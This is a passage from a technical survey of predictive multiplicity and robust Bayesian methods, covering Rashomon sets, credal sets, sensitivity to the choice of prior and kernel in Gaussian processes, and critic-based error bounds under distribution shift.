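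in bits. For any fixed weights, the best $q$ is the weighted average of the predictions, and the sum is then the mutual information. The maximum over $\pi$ picks the weights that make the mutual information as large as possible. So $C$ is an upper limit on the mutual information under any posterior confined to the set. In information theory the same formula gives the capacity of a noisy channel, which explains the name.

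The capacity runs from 1, when all the models make the same prediction, to the number of classes, when every class gets probability 1 from some model. In the earlier example, 99% of the posterior predicts (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and 1% predicts (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), so the mutual information is 0.024 nats. The capacity calculation gives the two predictions equal weight, which raises the mutual information to 0.46 nats, or 0.67 bits, and the capacity is 1.59. The capacity would be the same if only a billionth of the posterior made the second prediction.

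A larger set of models need not have a higher capacity. Hsu and du Pin Calmon compare three models that give one of two classes probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60 with two models that give it 0.85 and 0.10. The formula gives a capacity of 1.01 for the three models and 1.37 for the two. The second value also illustrates a drawback that Hsu and du Pin Calmon acknowledge, because 1.37 looks modest on a scale from 1 to 2 even though the two models strongly disagree.

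### Finding the extreme models

The Rashomon set of a neural network is far too large to list, but Hsu and du Pin Calmon prove that for each input, some subset with no more models than there are classes has the same capacity as the whole set. They look for suitable models by adversarial weight perturbation. For each class, they start from a trained network and change the network's weights by gradient steps that raise the probability of that class at the test point, stopping when the loss exceeds the tolerance. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm then finds the weights $\pi$ by repeatedly averaging the predictions and giving more weight to those far from the average.

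This search is nearly the same as QUAM's, but it was published a year before QUAM and for a different purpose. The main difference is that QUAM's steps also reduce the training loss, whereas adversarial weight perturbation uses the loss only to decide when to stop. Adversarial weight perturbation can therefore reach the edge of the Rashomon set early, in a direction where the loss rises quickly, and miss a more extreme model that fits equally well.

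In the main experiment, Hsu and du Pin Calmon compared the search with 100 networks trained from different random starts. They used two standard datasets for predicting income and reoffending, a survey of American high school students, and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The search found a higher capacity than the random starts did on the 1% and 5% of test inputs with the highest capacity. Even at a tolerance of 0.01, a significant fraction of inputs had some spread. Retraining 100 times therefore missed disagreements that a directed search could find, which supports the main argument for adversarial models.

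The search has to run again for every input and class, so it is slow on large datasets. Hsu and du Pin Calmon suggest a greedy selection for people who want to publish a few conflicting models instead of one. At each step, it adds the model that most increases the average capacity. On the reoffending data, ten models chosen this way reproduced most of the spread among 163 models.

### Sampling plausible models with dropout

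Retraining and adversarial weight perturbation both require a lot of repeated training. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) describes a method that needs less computation. It trains one network and then applies random dropout to it, at a rate low enough to keep the loss within the tolerance. Ordinary Monte Carlo dropout doesn't check the loss this way, so it can include networks that fit clearly worse. The paper argues that it therefore overestimates the spread among plausible models.

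In linear regression one can calculate how much a given rate costs. If dropout sets each weight $w_i$ to zero with probability $p$, the weight's variance is $p(1-p)w_i^2$. The sum of squared errors then rises on average by

$$p(1-p)\sum_i w_i^2 \sum_k x_{ki}^2,$$

where $x_{ki}$ is the value of feature $i$ in training example $k$. (The comparison is with a model whose weights are all multiplied by $1-p$.) With uncorrelated features of unit length, a dropout rate of 1% adds at most 0.99% of the sum of the squared targets. One can therefore choose the rate to suit the tolerance. The paper extends the argument to neural networks with very many parameters and reports that the method is 20 to 5,000 times faster than baselines such as retraining.

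Any finite collection of plausible models underestimates the spread, because a subset can't spread further than the whole set. The paper uses this to compare methods without knowing the true spread. If every model passes the loss check, the method that finds the larger spread is closer to the true one. Posterior averages can't be compared this way, because an estimate of an average can be too high or too low. But dropout produces all its models from one trained network, so it may miss the same distant regions that Monte Carlo dropout misses.

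### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability distributions considered possible for an outcome. It is usually convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. A simple way to build one is to take the lowest and highest probabilities that the plausible models give to each class, then include every distribution that stays within these intervals. If the models give "cat" a probability between 0.2 and 0.9 and "dog" a probability between 0.1 and 0.8, the prediction for the lion is these two intervals.

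Löhr and colleagues (2025) count a model as plausible if its relative likelihood reaches a chosen cut-off. They found that separately trained networks cluster around the best fit, so an ordinary ensemble covers only a small part of the plausible set. To reach the rest, they train 20 networks and stop each at a different target relative likelihood, with the targets spaced evenly between the cut-off and 1. With a cut-off of 0.6, for example, the targets are 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and so on.

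They also start each network biased towards a different class. Adding 100 to one class's raw score makes the untrained network give that class a probability of almost 1 for any input. Together the untrained networks cover every class, so the credal set starts at its widest and shrinks as they learn. With ordinary starting weights, the untrained networks would all give the classes nearly equal probabilities, so they would appear to agree before learning anything.

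Löhr and colleagues tested the credal sets against human judgements. Each CIFAR-10 test image had about 50 human labels, and each pair of sentences in ChaosNLI had 100 judgements on whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. They treated the distribution of labels for each input as its true distribution. Coverage is the share of test inputs whose true distribution lies in the credal set. Efficiency is one minus the average width of the intervals, so narrower intervals give higher efficiency. The last column of the table shows whether the uncertainty separates CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers.

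| Cut-off | ChaosNLI coverage | ChaosNLI efficiency | CIFAR-10 coverage | CIFAR-10 efficiency | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.948 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.906 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.862 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.739 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.582 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.957 |

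Lowering the cut-off raises coverage but makes the intervals wider. For ChaosNLI, an average interval width of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 gives little information about a sentence pair. The ordinary ensemble offers about as good a trade-off as the new method, but only at one combination of coverage and width. The new method's main advantage is that users can choose the trade-off and reach high coverage if they need it.

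The intervals get part of their coverage by including combinations of class probabilities that no network predicted. When Löhr and colleagues included only mixtures of the ensemble's predictions, its coverage fell from 0.45 to 0.30 on ChaosNLI and from 0.45 to zero on CIFAR-10.

The cut-offs are also much looser than they look. At a cut-off of 0.2, one of the CIFAR-10 networks labelled only 49% of the test images correctly, against about 94% for the best-fitting network. If the cut-off applied to the relative likelihood of the whole training set, it would allow a total loss of fit of only 1.6 nats, and a network this poor would exceed that within a few images. The ratio therefore seems to be an average per training example. That would allow a loss of 1.6 nats for each image, or about 80,000 nats over the 50,000 training images. Guessing all ten classes with equal probability loses 2.3 nats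 per image, so the cut-off excludes little more than guessing. Half-trained networks disagree about familiar images too, so unfamiliar ones no longer stand out, which explains the last column.

### Ranges without retraining

Training 20 networks takes too much compute when the models are large. In March 2026, Hofman and colleagues presented a method they call decalibration, which requires only the outputs of one trained model. It adds a constant $t$ to the model's raw score for one class, on every input, and finds the largest and smallest $t$ that keep the relative likelihood above the cut-off. The log likelihood is a concave function of $t$, so the allowed values form a single interval whose ends are easy to find. A ten-class problem takes 20 calculations, two per class, and the resulting constants can be used for any number of inputs. Hofman and colleagues applied the method to CLIP, which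 matches images to text, and TabPFN, a pre-trained model for tables. They didn't have CLIP's original training data, so they measured the likelihood on CIFAR-10's training images.

The shift turns a probability $p$ for the class into

$$\frac{p\,e^{t}}{1 - p + p\,e^{t}}.$$

The new probability depends on the input only through $p$, so every input with the same $p$ gets the same range. If the allowed shifts run from −1 to 1, a probability of 0.5 becomes a range from 0.27 to 0.73, and a probability of 0.99 becomes a range from 0.973 to 0.996. If a classifier gives the lion a 0.99 probability of being a cat, the lion gets the same narrow range as an ordinary cat with that probability. The method computes the range from one model's own confidence, so it can't show that a different model would make a contradictory prediction.

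A comparison published by Löhr and colleagues in October 2026 is consistent with this. For separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, decalibration had an AUROC of 0.911, compared with 0.971 for an ordinary ensemble with intervals and 0.980 for their local method, which relies on similar training examples. On microscope images of blood cells, the local method's intervals widened substantially as the images became more corrupted, while those of the other methods barely changed.

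### Acting on a range

The October work also addresses how to make a decision from a set of distributions. The goal is to limit the worst losses, measured by the conditional value-at-risk, for example the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For a single known distribution, this means ignoring losses below a threshold $v$ and minimising the expected excess. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5 nats. The best report is then about 0.61 and 0.39. Lowering the likelier outcome's probability to 0.61 adds no excess loss, because its loss only just reaches the threshold, and it reduces the loss if the other outcome occurs.

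If the distribution is uncertain, the rule chooses the report or action $a$ with the smallest expected excess under the worst distribution in the credal set $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$\min_{a}\, \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\max(\text{loss}(a, y) - v,\, 0)\big]$$

Löhr and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated driving task. A short route crosses three hazardous cells and is better on average than a long detour, but about 27% of drives along the short route end in a crash. The agent learns from records in which each hazardous cell appears only a few times. If the risk is 10% per cell, five records of a cell contain no crash 59% of the time, and the estimated risk is then zero. With a relative-likelihood cut-off of 0.15, five crash-free records are compatible with any risk up to 32%.

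An agent that maximised average reward took the short route every time. An agent that tried to limit the worst losses but trusted the point estimates also took it when there were few records. The agent that used the credal sets never crashed, but it gave up some average reward to do so. If the cells had been harmless, it would have kept taking the detour until the records ruled out a serious risk.

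### The range or the average

People who prefer sets argue that averaging requires a prior, which is hard to choose and strongly affects the result. Löhr and colleagues add that any probability distribution over models assumes more than dividing them into plausible and implausible ones. A set also shows predictions that only a few of the plausible models make. In the driving task, an average could have hidden a serious risk because many models predicted that the road was safe.

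The usual objection is that a range doesn't show how much support each prediction has. The range is equally wide whether the models that disagree with the reference model hold half of the posterior probability or only a billionth of it. A loose cut-off then makes nearly every prediction look uncertain, as it did in the test with house numbers.

Defenders of sets can reply that the shares of support are unreliable, since they often reflect how training happened to go. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (September 2026) trained 100 networks for each source of randomness, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the data or only the dropout pattern. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer networks with near-best accuracy, but those networks disagreed more. Varying the data order or dropout pattern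 generally produced more near-best networks, which mostly agreed. The result of counting trained networks therefore depends on which source of randomness one varies. Even networks that predicted the same class often relied on different features.

This is a good argument against counting ensemble members, but a weaker one against the posterior, which doesn't depend on the training procedure. In practice, the set has the same problem, because its measured width also depends on which networks training finds.

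Defenders can answer the objection about loose cut-offs by noting that the cut-off is at least explicit, and that one can report the range at several cut-offs. Lowering the cut-off can only widen the range, so a label that becomes likely only at a very low cut-off has weak support. Reporting several ranges recovers some of the information that a single range discards, although it shows how well the best model for each label fits, not how many models favour that label.

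Very flexible networks are a harder problem for sets of plausible models because they can learn any label for one added input. The exact range of predictions would therefore run from nearly 0 to nearly 1 at almost every input. A better search then makes the reported range less informative, and the range is useful only because the search misses most of the plausible models. A posterior average can avoid this if networks that make an exception for a single input together have little posterior probability. Keeping a range informative requires restricting the models in advance, which favours some models before the data come in, much as a prior does.

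## Searching over the prior and the model's assumptions

All the methods so far take the prior and the type of model as given. The search over weights, for example, changes a network's parameters but not its architecture or prior. Even an exactly computed posterior depends on these choices. If a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses, a uniform prior gives a 73% probability that the coin favours heads. A prior that puts 10% on the coin being exactly fair, and spreads the other 90% evenly over all possible biases, gives 58% from the same tosses.

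### Robust Bayesian analysis

*An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Berger) defines the field as the study of "the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". Its premise is that nobody can state a prior exactly. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) quotes two founders of modern Bayesian statistics, de Finetti and Savage, conceding that personal probabilities are vague.

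A local analysis measures how fast the answer changes with small changes to the prior. A global analysis chooses a class of acceptable priors, computes the posterior answer for each, and reports the lowest and highest answers. The posteriors form a credal set like those in the previous section, except that the prior varies instead of the fit to the data.

The field was very active from the 1980s to the mid-1990s. Interest then declined, according to Watson and Holmes, because new sampling methods let statisticians use much more flexible models. They argued for a revival because datasets had outgrown carefully built models and many popular approximations were misspecified by design.

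Choosing the class of priors is the difficult step. *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) repeats Berger's criteria: the class should be easy to specify and interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the real doubt about the prior, and extensible to many dimensions. These criteria conflict. A class of bell curves with a range of means and widths is convenient but may be too narrow. A class that fixes only the probabilities of a few intervals is natural to ask an expert about, but it includes very strange priors.

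### A coin under a contaminated prior

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied a class that starts from one base prior $\pi_0$ and replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of it:

$$\Gamma = \{(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0 + \varepsilon\, q \;:\; q \in \mathcal{Q}\}$$

The contamination $q$ can be any distribution in the set $\mathcal{Q}$. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution, there is a simple formula for the range. Let $P(A)$ be the posterior probability of a hypothesis $A$ under the base prior. Let $r(A)$ be the highest likelihood of any parameter value in $A$, divided by the average likelihood under the base prior, and let $A^c$ be the opposite hypothesis. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, give a result from Huber (1973). With $\varepsilon^* = \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$,

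$$P_{\text{low}}(A) = \frac{P(A)}{1+\varepsilon^* r(A^c)}, \qquad P_{\text{high}}(A) = \frac{P(A)+\varepsilon^* r(A)}{1+\varepsilon^* r(A)}.$$

For the coin with six heads in ten tosses, we use a uniform base prior and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so $\varepsilon^* = 1/9$. The hypothesis $A$ is that the probability of heads $\theta$ is above 0.5. The average likelihood is 1/2310. The highest likelihood in $A$ is at $\theta = 0.6$, where $r(A) = 2.76$, and the highest outside $A$ is at $\theta = 0.5$, where $r(A^c) = 2.26$. The posterior probability of $A$ therefore ranges from 0.58 to 0.79, compared with 0.73 under the base prior.

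The lower end of the range comes from putting the whole contamination on 0.5, a sensible belief about a coin, and the upper end from putting it all on 0.6, which hardly anyone would have singled out before seeing the tosses. If we allow only contaminations that are symmetric about 0.5 and peak there, the range becomes 0.58 to 0.73. Berger and Berliner considered restrictions of this kind, and Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, derived the ranges for contaminations with a single peak.

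More data do not always narrow the range. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the uniform base prior gives a 95% probability that $\theta$ is between 0.57 and 0.63. A contamination on one value just outside this interval can reduce that probability to 67%. With 60,000 heads in 100,000 tosses, the 95% interval is ten times narrower, and a contamination just outside it can reduce its probability to 18%. The uniform prior spreads its probability over values that the data have ruled out, so prior probability concentrated on one value close to the best fit gains a larger share of the posterior as the data accumulate.

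Al-Labadi and Evans show that the range is also wide when the data contradict the base prior. Suppose the base prior is as strong as having already seen 49 heads and 49 tails, and then ten tosses all land heads. Under the base prior, the probability that $\theta$ is below 0.7 is still above 99.9%. With 10% contamination, the lower limit on that probability is about 1%.

Larger classes of priors can make the range of posterior answers too wide to be useful. Pericchi notes that the class of all priors usually gives posterior probabilities ranging from 0 to 1. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) finds robustness for classes with a finite number of parameters, but extreme sensitivity for classes that fix only a finite number of features of an otherwise unrestricted prior. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015)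 adds that robustness and learning conflict to some degree, because a constraint strong enough to keep the answer stable can also prevent the data from changing it.

Most statisticians avoid the full calculation and try a few alternative priors. Odnoblyudova, Dellaporta and Briol (2026), in *A computationally-tractable measure of global sensitivity for sampling-based Bayesian inference*, warn that this can easily miss plausible choices that lead to different conclusions, which is the same weakness that a small ensemble has among networks. They search for the prior that changes the posterior most, using samples from only one reference posterior. At each sample they compare the slopes of the two log posteriors:

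$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \text{ref}}\left\| \nabla \log p_{\text{ref}}(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) - \nabla \log p_{\lambda}(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \right\|^2$$

Here $\lambda$ stands for the settings of the alternative prior. If only the prior changes, the likelihood cancels and the calculation needs no new sampling. For many standard families of priors, the result is a convex quadratic function of suitably chosen settings. If each setting has a lower and an upper limit, the worst case is at a corner, where every setting is at one of its limits. Ten settings have 1,024 corners, which a computer can check individually. But the raw number is hard to interpret and depends on how one writes the parameters. The measure also uses slopes, which contain little information about the relative heights of separate peaks, so it can miss a prior that shifts probability from one peak to another.

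### Gaussian processes and kernels

The prior is hard to study on its own in neural networks, because any odd result could come from a poor approximation to the posterior. Gaussian processes largely avoid this problem. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Choosing the kernel $k(x, x')$ sets the prior over functions, because the kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs and so determines how smooth the functions are and how quickly they vary.

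Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between the test point $x_*$ and the training inputs, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the outcomes $y$. For a prior with mean zero, the posterior mean and variance of the function at the test point are

$$\mu_* = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad v_* = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

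For example, the squared exponential kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$ gives a covariance of 0.61 between inputs one unit apart and 0.01 between inputs three units apart. After one noiseless observation of 1, the prediction one unit away is 0.61 with variance 0.63. Three units away, the prediction is 0.01 with variance almost 1, nearly the same as with no data.

Once the kernel's settings are fixed, the variance depends only on the kernel, the noise level and where the training inputs lie, not on the outcomes $y$. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) argues that the squared exponential (Gaussian) kernel is by far the most brittle of the common choices. Its functions are so smooth that data from one small region nearly determine them everywhere, so the variance shrinks even far from the data. Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, give much larger variances.

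### Searching for an interchangeable kernel

In *Measuring the robustness of Gaussian processes to kernel choice*, Stephenson, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) asked whether decisions would change under another kernel that expresses the same beliefs. Users usually know only something vague about the function, such as that it is smooth, and then pick one of a few standard kernels. Stephenson and colleagues call two kernels qualitatively interchangeable if a user's beliefs give no reason to prefer either.

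Let $F(k)$ be the quantity that determines the decision and $L$ the threshold, and suppose the original kernel $k_0$ gives $F(k_0) < L$. The decision is non-robust if some kernel $k_1$ is interchangeable with $k_0$ and has $F(k_1) \ge L$. The procedure searches for the highest $F$ among kernels within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original and increases $\varepsilon$ until the decision changes. The user then judges whether the new kernel is acceptable. QUAM works in the opposite order. It first fixes how implausible a model may be and then looks for the largest disagreement.

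There are two versions of the search. One keeps the kernel stationary, so that it depends only on the difference $\tau$ between two inputs. Such a kernel is a weighted combination of cosine waves:

$$k(\tau) = \int_0^\infty \cos(2\pi\omega\tau)\,S(\omega)\,d\omega$$

The search changes the weight $S(\omega)$ at 100 frequencies by gradient steps and resets any weight that moves by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The other version allows non-stationary kernels by shifting the inputs before applying the original kernel. A small neural network $h$ sets the shift, so $k(x,x') = k_0(x+h(x),\, x'+h(x'))$, and a penalty keeps the shifts small.

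Stephenson and colleagues propose two tests of whether a new kernel is interchangeable with the original. In the visual test, the user compares functions drawn from the two kernels' priors using the same random numbers, so any difference comes from the kernels. The numerical test computes the 2-Wasserstein distance between the priors at the training inputs. A distance of 0.1 means the standard deviations at any input differ by at most 0.1. To judge whether a distance is large, they refit the original kernel's settings to resampled versions of the data and measure how far the refitted kernels are from the original. The new kernel passes if its distance is no larger than is typical of these refits.

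This yardstick gets stricter with more data because the refits vary less, so almost any kernel passes when there is little data and almost none passes when there is plenty. Stephenson and colleagues therefore don't treat a large distance as proof that two kernels express different beliefs. The distance also leaves out the test point, so it can miss a change that affects the prior only there.

### Decisions that changed and decisions that held

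The synthetic example has 24 data points and a squared exponential kernel, and a change of 0.01 in the posterior mean counts as a different decision. At a test point beyond the data, a tiny change to the kernel was enough to change the decision, and draws from the original and altered priors looked identical. At a test point among dense data, changing the decision required a kernel whose functions had much lower peaks, and this kernel failed both tests. The paper's appendix describes a different set of points, but the outcome is the same. Because the threshold is so small, the example is useful mainly as a check that the method behaves as expected.

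The heart-rate example uses a threshold of 130 beats per minute, at which some hospital alarms go off. The model adds a squared exponential kernel for trends over hours to a Matérn kernel for variation over minutes. The decision depends on whether the 95th percentile of the predicted heart rate an hour and a half ahead exceeds 130. For a patient whose heart rate was rising, this percentile was below 130 under the original kernel. Changing the frequency weights by up to 24% raised it above 130, and the new kernel passed both tests. For a second patient, whose heart rate was below 80 and falling, the search reached 130 only with a prior that had visibly larger swings, and that prior failed both tests.

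The third example is a well-known forecast of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, based on data up to 2003. Levels reached 415 parts per million in 2019, more than three standard deviations above the forecast. Stephenson and colleagues shifted the inputs of every part of the kernel except the seasonal cycle, and found an interchangeable kernel that predicted 415. They got a similar result starting from a kernel chosen by an automatic selection procedure. This shows that the original forecast's narrow error band came partly from an arbitrary choice of kernel. It is not evidence that the new kernel forecasts better, because the search was aimed at a value already known to be right.

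In the last example, a Gaussian process equivalent to an infinitely wide neural network classified handwritten digits after training on 1,000 images. For each of 1,000 test images, the search looked for a separate kernel that would give the image a chosen wrong label, and it found one every time. All the new kernels were much closer to the original than kernels with slightly different settings were. But the distance was measured only on the training images, and a flexible shift can move one test image towards another class while barely moving those. The result is therefore more worrying as a form of tampering than as a sign that the 1,000 labels were in doubt.

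The choice of distance also affected some results. With two of the five alternatives that Stephenson and colleagues tried, the rising heart rate and the synthetic extrapolation no longer counted as non-robust. The results for carbon dioxide and digits stayed the same under all five.

### A bad approximation or the wrong posterior

Let $\hat v$ be the answer a method reports, $v(\pi)$ the exact answer under the prior $\pi$ that it used, and $v(\pi')$ the exact answer under the prior that the user would endorse on reflection. The total error is then

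$$\hat v - v(\pi') = \big[\hat v - v(\pi)\big] + \big[v(\pi) - v(\pi')\big].$$

The first bracket is the approximation error, and a search over weights under a fixed prior tests for it by looking for plausible networks that the method missed. The second is the error from the assumptions, and a search over priors or kernels tests for it. The heart-rate model has almost no approximation error, because its posterior follows from a formula once the kernel's settings have been fitted, but its decision still changed with the prior.

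Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found a neural network that passes the first test and fails the second. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always zero. The weights on these pixels have no effect on the training outputs, so their exact posterior equals their prior. If noise brightens the corners of a test image, each sampled network multiplies the noise by random weights. With 100 such pixels at full brightness and a prior standard deviation of 0.1 per weight, the random input to one unit has a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the same weights to zero, so the network ignores the noise.

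Better sampling can't solve this, because the random weights are part of the exact posterior. The same problem arises whenever some combination of input features is constant in the training data. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, an average of networks sampled with HMC had 44% accuracy, compared with 69% for one ordinary network. On normal photographs, the average was more than five points better. Izmailov and colleagues then changed only the prior, giving first-layer weights a small variance in directions where the training images hardly vary. Accuracy on corrupted images improved substantially and became competitive with deep ensembles, though a single network was still better on photographs with altered contrast.

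Deep ensembles did well here because their members also have near-zero weights on the dead pixels. The ensembles approximate the original posterior poorly, but this error partly cancels the error in the prior. Improving an approximation can therefore make predictions worse, and good predictions don't prove that the approximation was accurate.

The model family can be wrong as well. Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, explain that when no member of the family is right, the posterior generally concentrates on the members closest to the truth in KL divergence as data accumulate. Watson and Holmes give the example of fitting a bell curve to data from an exponential distribution, which has no negative values. If the true mean is 1, the fitted curve has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and it puts 16% of outcomes below zero. With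 enough data, all the plausible bell curves agree on this figure, so searching over their parameters, or over ordinary priors for those parameters, would find no disagreement. Finding it requires a search over other families. The kernel study doesn't do this either, since it keeps the Gaussian process and the Gaussian noise fixed.

### Who decides which priors are acceptable

Stephenson and colleagues separate sensitivity, which anyone can measure, from robustness, which depends on the user's beliefs and on how large a change matters. An analyst who wants a firm conclusion can choose a narrow class of priors, while a critic can choose a wide one. Their method makes the choice of priors easier to debate because it produces a specific prior that changes the decision. A doctor can look at heart-rate curves drawn from that prior and judge whether they resemble those of real patients.

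Clinical trials sometimes take priors from several experts. *bayprior* (2026) describes software that pools these priors and recalculates the result over a grid of alternative priors. In its example with two experts, the estimated response rate stayed above the 30% threshold everywhere on the grid. But the software first replaces the pooled prior with a single standard distribution that has the same mean and spread, then varies only that distribution's parameters. If the experts disagree sharply, the pooled prior can have two peaks, and no prior near the centre of this grid has that shape.

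Another option is to weight the alternatives by evidence instead of treating them all as equally acceptable. *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors* (2026) gives an example in which a decision depends on how common two traits are in a population. The smallest change that reverses the decision makes both traits rare, but existing evidence makes such a population improbable. The more realistic populations that reverse it have one rare trait and one common trait, so researchers relying on a worst-case search would have checked the wrong thing. But weighting requires a probability distribution over the alternatives, and people can disagree about it just as they did about the original prior.

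Pericchi distinguishes a class of reasonable priors, in which every member must be believable, from a reasonable class, in which only the resulting upper and lower limits matter. A single strange prior is a valid objection to the first kind of class but not necessarily to the second. The first standard is hard to apply directly to neural networks because nobody has beliefs about individual weights, but people can still judge what a prior implies for predictions. In the MNIST example, someone who would never expect the black corners of an image to affect which digit it shows has good reason to reject the standard prior.

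## What a search for disagreement can guarantee

A search that finds a plausible model or prior leading to a different answer gives a warning, but the same kind of search might also give reassurance. If the worst outcome predicted by any plausible model is acceptable, and the truth is among those models, then the true outcome must be acceptable too. Researchers have used this reasoning to derive two bounds, one on a classifier's error rate on a new kind of data and one on the chance that an AI system's action does harm.

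### A critic for unlabelled data

Suppose a hospital has trained a classifier on its labelled scans, and a clinic with a different scanner wants to use it. Nobody has labelled the clinic's scans, so the error rate there is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, bound this error rate by training a second classifier, called the critic. The critic learns to agree with the original classifier on the hospital's scans (the source data) and to disagree with it as often as possible on the clinic's scans (the target data). The critic is an adversarial model for all the clinic's scans together, whereas QUAM searches for new models at every test point.

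Let $\epsilon_S(h, h')$ be the share of source inputs to which classifiers $h$ and $h'$ give different labels, and $\epsilon_T(h, h')$ the same share for target inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is

$$\Delta(h, h') = \epsilon_T(h, h') - \epsilon_S(h, h').$$

Let $y^*$ be the true labelling, which gives every input its correct label. A classifier's disagreement with $y^*$ is its error rate, so adding and subtracting the source error gives a short lemma:

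$$\epsilon_T(h, y^*) = \epsilon_S(h, y^*) + \big[\epsilon_T(h, y^*) - \epsilon_S(h, y^*)\big] = \epsilon_S(h, y^*) + \Delta(h, y^*)$$

The target error equals the source error plus the discrepancy with the true labelling. The hospital can measure the source error, but not the discrepancy, because the target labels are unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore assume that the critic $h'$ disagrees at least as much as the truth does:

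$$\Delta(h, y^*) \le \Delta(h, h')$$

For example, suppose the classifier is wrong on 5% of source inputs, and the critic differs from it on 3% of source inputs and 33% of target inputs. The critic's discrepancy is 30 percentage points, so the target error is at most 35%, apart from sampling error. With $n_S$ source examples and $n_T$ target examples, the allowance for sampling error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}},$$

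where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that an unlucky sample makes the bound fail. For $\delta = 0.01$ and 10,000 examples of each kind, the allowance is 3.4 percentage points. Some of the test sets in the experiments had only 68 target examples, which raises it to about 19 points.

The bound requires only that the critic disagrees with the classifier at least as much as the true labelling does. This assumption is plausible because the critic is trained to disagree with the classifier on every target input, and the true labelling was not chosen to do that. If it had been, the classifier would get every target input wrong, which hardly ever happens. Critics are linear functions of the original network's internal features or of its raw class scores. The true labelling may not be one of these functions, but the bound doesn't require it to be.

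Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error. Adding the source error to both sides of the assumption gives the bound. The proof therefore can't make the bound more credible than the assumption, and the main evidence for both is how often the bound has held.

### How often the bound held

The experiments covered 11 image datasets, including satellite photographs and medical images, with several kinds of shift and several training methods. The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy on the target data and the share of cases in which the bound held. For comparison, the top row shows a method that estimates accuracy from the network's confidence and was not designed as a bound.

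| Method | Average gap, ordinary training | Bound held | Average gap, domain-adversarial training | Bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | 0.067 | 30% | 0.084 | 18% |
| Critic on internal features | 0.281 | 100% | 0.192 | 100% |
| Critic on class scores | 0.150 | 99% | 0.094 | 75% |
| Critic on class scores, no sampling allowance | 0.083 | 76% | 0.064 | 42% |

With ordinary training, the bound was very reliable but loose. A critic that can use all the internal features finds more disagreement than one limited to the class scores. Its bound therefore never failed, but it was nearly twice as far from the actual accuracy as the other critic's bound.

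Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the failures under domain-adversarial training, which makes source and target inputs look alike in the network's features in the hope that the classifier will then work on both. If a critic had a large discrepancy, one could tell the inputs apart by guessing "source" wherever the critic agrees with the classifier and "target" wherever it disagrees. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, this guess is right with probability $(1+\Delta)/2$. Training that makes the inputs hard to tell apart by their features therefore also prevents a large discrepancy, even if the classifier makes many mistakes on the target data.

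A small set of labels would do about as well. With 100 randomly chosen, labelled target images, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99% confidence that the true error is at most 15 percentage points above the measured error. That margin is the same as the average gap for a critic on class scores, and the bound needs no assumption about critics. The critic is therefore most useful where even 100 labels are too expensive or would come too late.

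### Weaker and stronger critics

Two papers from 2025 changed how the critic is trained. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, noticed that the critic's training goals conflict where source and target data overlap. If some of the clinic's scans are just like the hospital's, the critic has to both agree and disagree with the classifier on the same kind of scan. Mishra and Liu train a separate classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and reduce the critic's reward for disagreeing on target inputs that look like source inputs.

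The critic then disagrees less, which tightens the bound. For class scores and ordinary training, the average gap fell from 0.153 to 0.119, but the bound held in 93% of cases, down from 99%. With $\delta = 0.01$, sampling error should make the bound fail in only about 1% of cases.

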